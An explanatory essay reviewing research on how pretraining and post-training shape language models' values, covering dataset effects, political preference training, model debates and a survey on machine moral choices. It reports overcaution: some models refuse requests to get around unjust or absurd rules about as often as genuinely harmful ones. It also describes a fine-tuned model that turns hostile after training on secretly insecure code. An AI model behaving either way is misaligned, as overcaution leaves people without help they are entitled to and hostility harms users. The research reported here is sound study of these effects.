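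In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained copies of four pretrained models on each of two popular sets of sample answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains artificial tasks meant to teach a model to follow instructions. They then asked the trained models 550 questions on 11 topics and used another model, GPT-4o, to label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

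The sample answers used in training made a large difference. On questions about immigration, training one of the models on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The change with WildChat came within about the first tenth of the training.

The next stage, which uses people's preferences between answers, usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset express nearly the same values. They call the changes minimal, which seems too strong because one method raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 27 points. They found that preference training can reshape a model's values when the two answers differ more clearly.

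Some of these "values" may only be ways of speaking. The chatbot answers in WildChat came from a model that tended to avoid taking sides, and a copy trained on them may have learned to sound neutral too. Either way, the difference did not come from the pretraining text, which was the same for both copies.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions themselves. They took survey questions on which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another, and built 11 training sets, with the Democratic share of answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They did the same for groups that differed in education and religion. They measured the result with

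agreement score = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's majority answer.

Copies of one pretrained model ended up with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. The models also exaggerated whichever opinion was more common in their training sets. For example, a model trained on a set that was 70% Democratic might side with the Democrats on 90% of the questions. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced this exaggeration but did not stop them learning the preference.

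These scores are for questions that post-training had covered in different words. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far, even though post-training had not included the Democratic answers to those questions. The models had presumably learned from the pretraining text which opinions tend to go together, and post-training changed which set of opinions they expressed.

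Yang Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the preferences. Training a model to imitate a roughly balanced set of answers made it neutral again, but a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers left much of the old preference in place. A strongly Republican model needed a clear majority of Democratic answers to become neutral with this method. So two models can finish training on the same balanced data and still disagree because of what they learned earlier.

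### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can change a model's values without mentioning values. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws they had not asked for and did not know about. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. Since the code was the same in both cases, the change seems to have come from what writing it implied about the writer.

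Yang Liu and colleagues found something similar when they trained smaller "student" models to imitate models they had given political preferences. The students picked up the preferences even though the training material contained no explicit questions about opinions. So it is hard to be sure that any set of examples is free of values, especially if another model wrote it.

These experiments count strongly against the idea that a large body of human text produces one set of values that later training can barely change. The text may still have an influence, since Betley's model might have become hostile in such a recognisable way only because human writing contains so many villains.

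### Whether larger models have more similar preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. From each model's choices, they gave every outcome a utility score, which is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. Larger models had more similar scores, even when they came from different families. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because the models learned from similar pretraining text.

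Other experiments raise doubts about what the scores measure. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently depending on the context they were working in. If a model's preferences change with context, two models may appear to have similar preferences in one setting but not in another.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a test of whether models' preferences are coherent. His team wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one before, and compared every statement with 30 alternatives. For instance, a model that usually prefers saving ten lives to some alternative should prefer saving a hundred lives to it at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model that had only been pretrained scored 10%.

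If this is typical, a pretrained model hardly has a single set of preferences that other models could share. Lazar suspects it is more like a mixture of many characters and that post-training brings out one of them, but he has not yet tested this. The larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison may have become more alike because their developers trained them to play similar characters.

### Three models judge everyday quarrels

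Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the disputes that divided the forum's readers most. All were recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. The models could choose among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault, that the other person was, or that nobody was.

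Before any debate, GPT and Claude gave the same verdict in 66% of cases, GPT and Gemini in 54%, and Claude and Gemini in 53%. Some of this agreement could be due to chance. In their debates with each other, GPT initially blamed only the other person in 85% of cases and Gemini did so in 51%, so both would have done this in about 43% of cases even if their verdicts had been unrelated.

When two models disagreed, each then saw the other's reasons and could change its verdict, for up to four rounds in all. By the end, only 9% to 17% of the disputes remained unresolved, but some models changed their verdicts more often than others. In debates between GPT and Gemini, GPT changed its first verdict in only 0.6% of cases, while Gemini changed its verdict in 41%. When the models spoke in turn instead of at the same time, the order also affected the verdicts, especially those of GPT and Gemini. Agreement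 after a debate therefore partly reflects which model gives way, as well as which arguments are good.

The models also gave different reasons. GPT mentioned personal autonomy and honest communication more often, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathetic dialogue. When two models agreed on a verdict, they typically shared about three of the five values that Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed for each answer. The forum's readers disagreed about these cases too. For many of them, the human data contain no single answer to learn, so the models' disagreement doesn't show that they failed to learn human morality.

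### Which human judgments a machine would have to match

Even a machine designed to follow human morality would need a way to identify which human judgments apply to it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Some judged a repairman, others a repair robot, others a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, and others the engineers.

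The share of people who thought diverting the train was permissible was 71% for both the repairman and the robot. It fell to 62% when the description mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot, and 63% thought the engineers could permissibly program it to divert the train. The difference between 71% and 62% is barely statistically significant, and the difference between 71% and 63% narrowly misses significance. The experiment also used only one artificial dilemma and participants from one country.

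If the effect is real, it could mean that people accept a terrible choice in an emergency but don't want anyone to turn it into a policy. It could also mean that they dislike leaving such decisions to machines. Either way, a machine that followed people's views on what a repairman may do would sometimes go against their views on what its programmers should make it do. The wording of the question also matters, since 89 people said both that diverting the train was impermissible and that someone should do it.

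### Why agreement between chat models proves little

Companies post-train all of the most widely used models to be helpful, polite and harmless. Anthropic trains Claude using a long document about the character it should have, and OpenAI has written a "model spec" describing how its models should behave. If two such models condemn cruelty, it may be because human text led them to or because their companies wanted them to.

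Developers also often train one model on another's answers, using datasets such as WildChat and Alpaca. Ten models that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one, just as ten societies may if they inherited their moral rules from a common ancestor.

Where companies have different aims, their models can differ noticeably. Lazar's team asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. OpenAI's models refused these requests almost as often as requests they had good reason to refuse. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, helped with many of both, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Lazar thinks OpenAI's instructions explain its models' behaviour. This seems plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how each company trained its models.

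Post-training may still depend on what a model has already learned, since a few thousand examples could hardly teach it everything it needs to know about promises, grief or medical consent. Lazar points out that models seem to pick up a good deal of moral understanding just from learning to predict text, and finds it puzzling that they reason well about ethics when that text contains so much bad reasoning.

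Part of the answer may be that a model can predict a moral view without holding it, since it has to be able to continue both a sermon against cruelty and a speech in favour of it. Lazar similarly distinguishes recognising reasons from acting on them, and says his work is mostly about recognising them. His team found that models could write marking guides for moral arguments about as well as philosophers could. But a model could do this and still behave badly, as the orthogonality thesis suggests.

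### What a clean test would need

Bhatia and colleagues leave separating the effects of pretraining and post-training to future work. A clean test would train several networks of different designs on the same fixed body of text. Researchers would then have to teach the networks to answer questions without teaching them what to value, perhaps using only examples about arithmetic and spelling. People or simple programs would have to write the examples, because model-written examples might pass on that model's preferences.

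The researchers could next train copies of each network towards opposite values, using the same number of examples for each. If human text pulls a network towards human values, it should take fewer examples to make the network care about suffering than to make it indifferent, and the concern should survive unrelated training better than the indifference does. They would also have to measure separately what the network predicts most people would say about a new dilemma, what verdict it gives when asked for its own, and what it does in a practical task when nobody mentions ethics.

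To learn whether facts alone can produce values, researchers would need a second body of training text with the same facts but no moral judgments. This would be very hard to make, because people rarely describe human affairs without evaluating them. Removing every sentence that says cruelty is wrong would still leave thousands of stories in which readers are meant to hate the cruel characters. Removing the word "cruel" as well would also remove some of the facts, if Hilary Putnam was right that nobody can fully separate what the word describes from the judgment it expresses.

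Even training a network to answer questions is not neutral, because the network learns either to avoid taking sides by giving balanced answers or to take them by giving direct ones. Researchers would therefore have to try many kinds of later training and see which values appeared after every kind.
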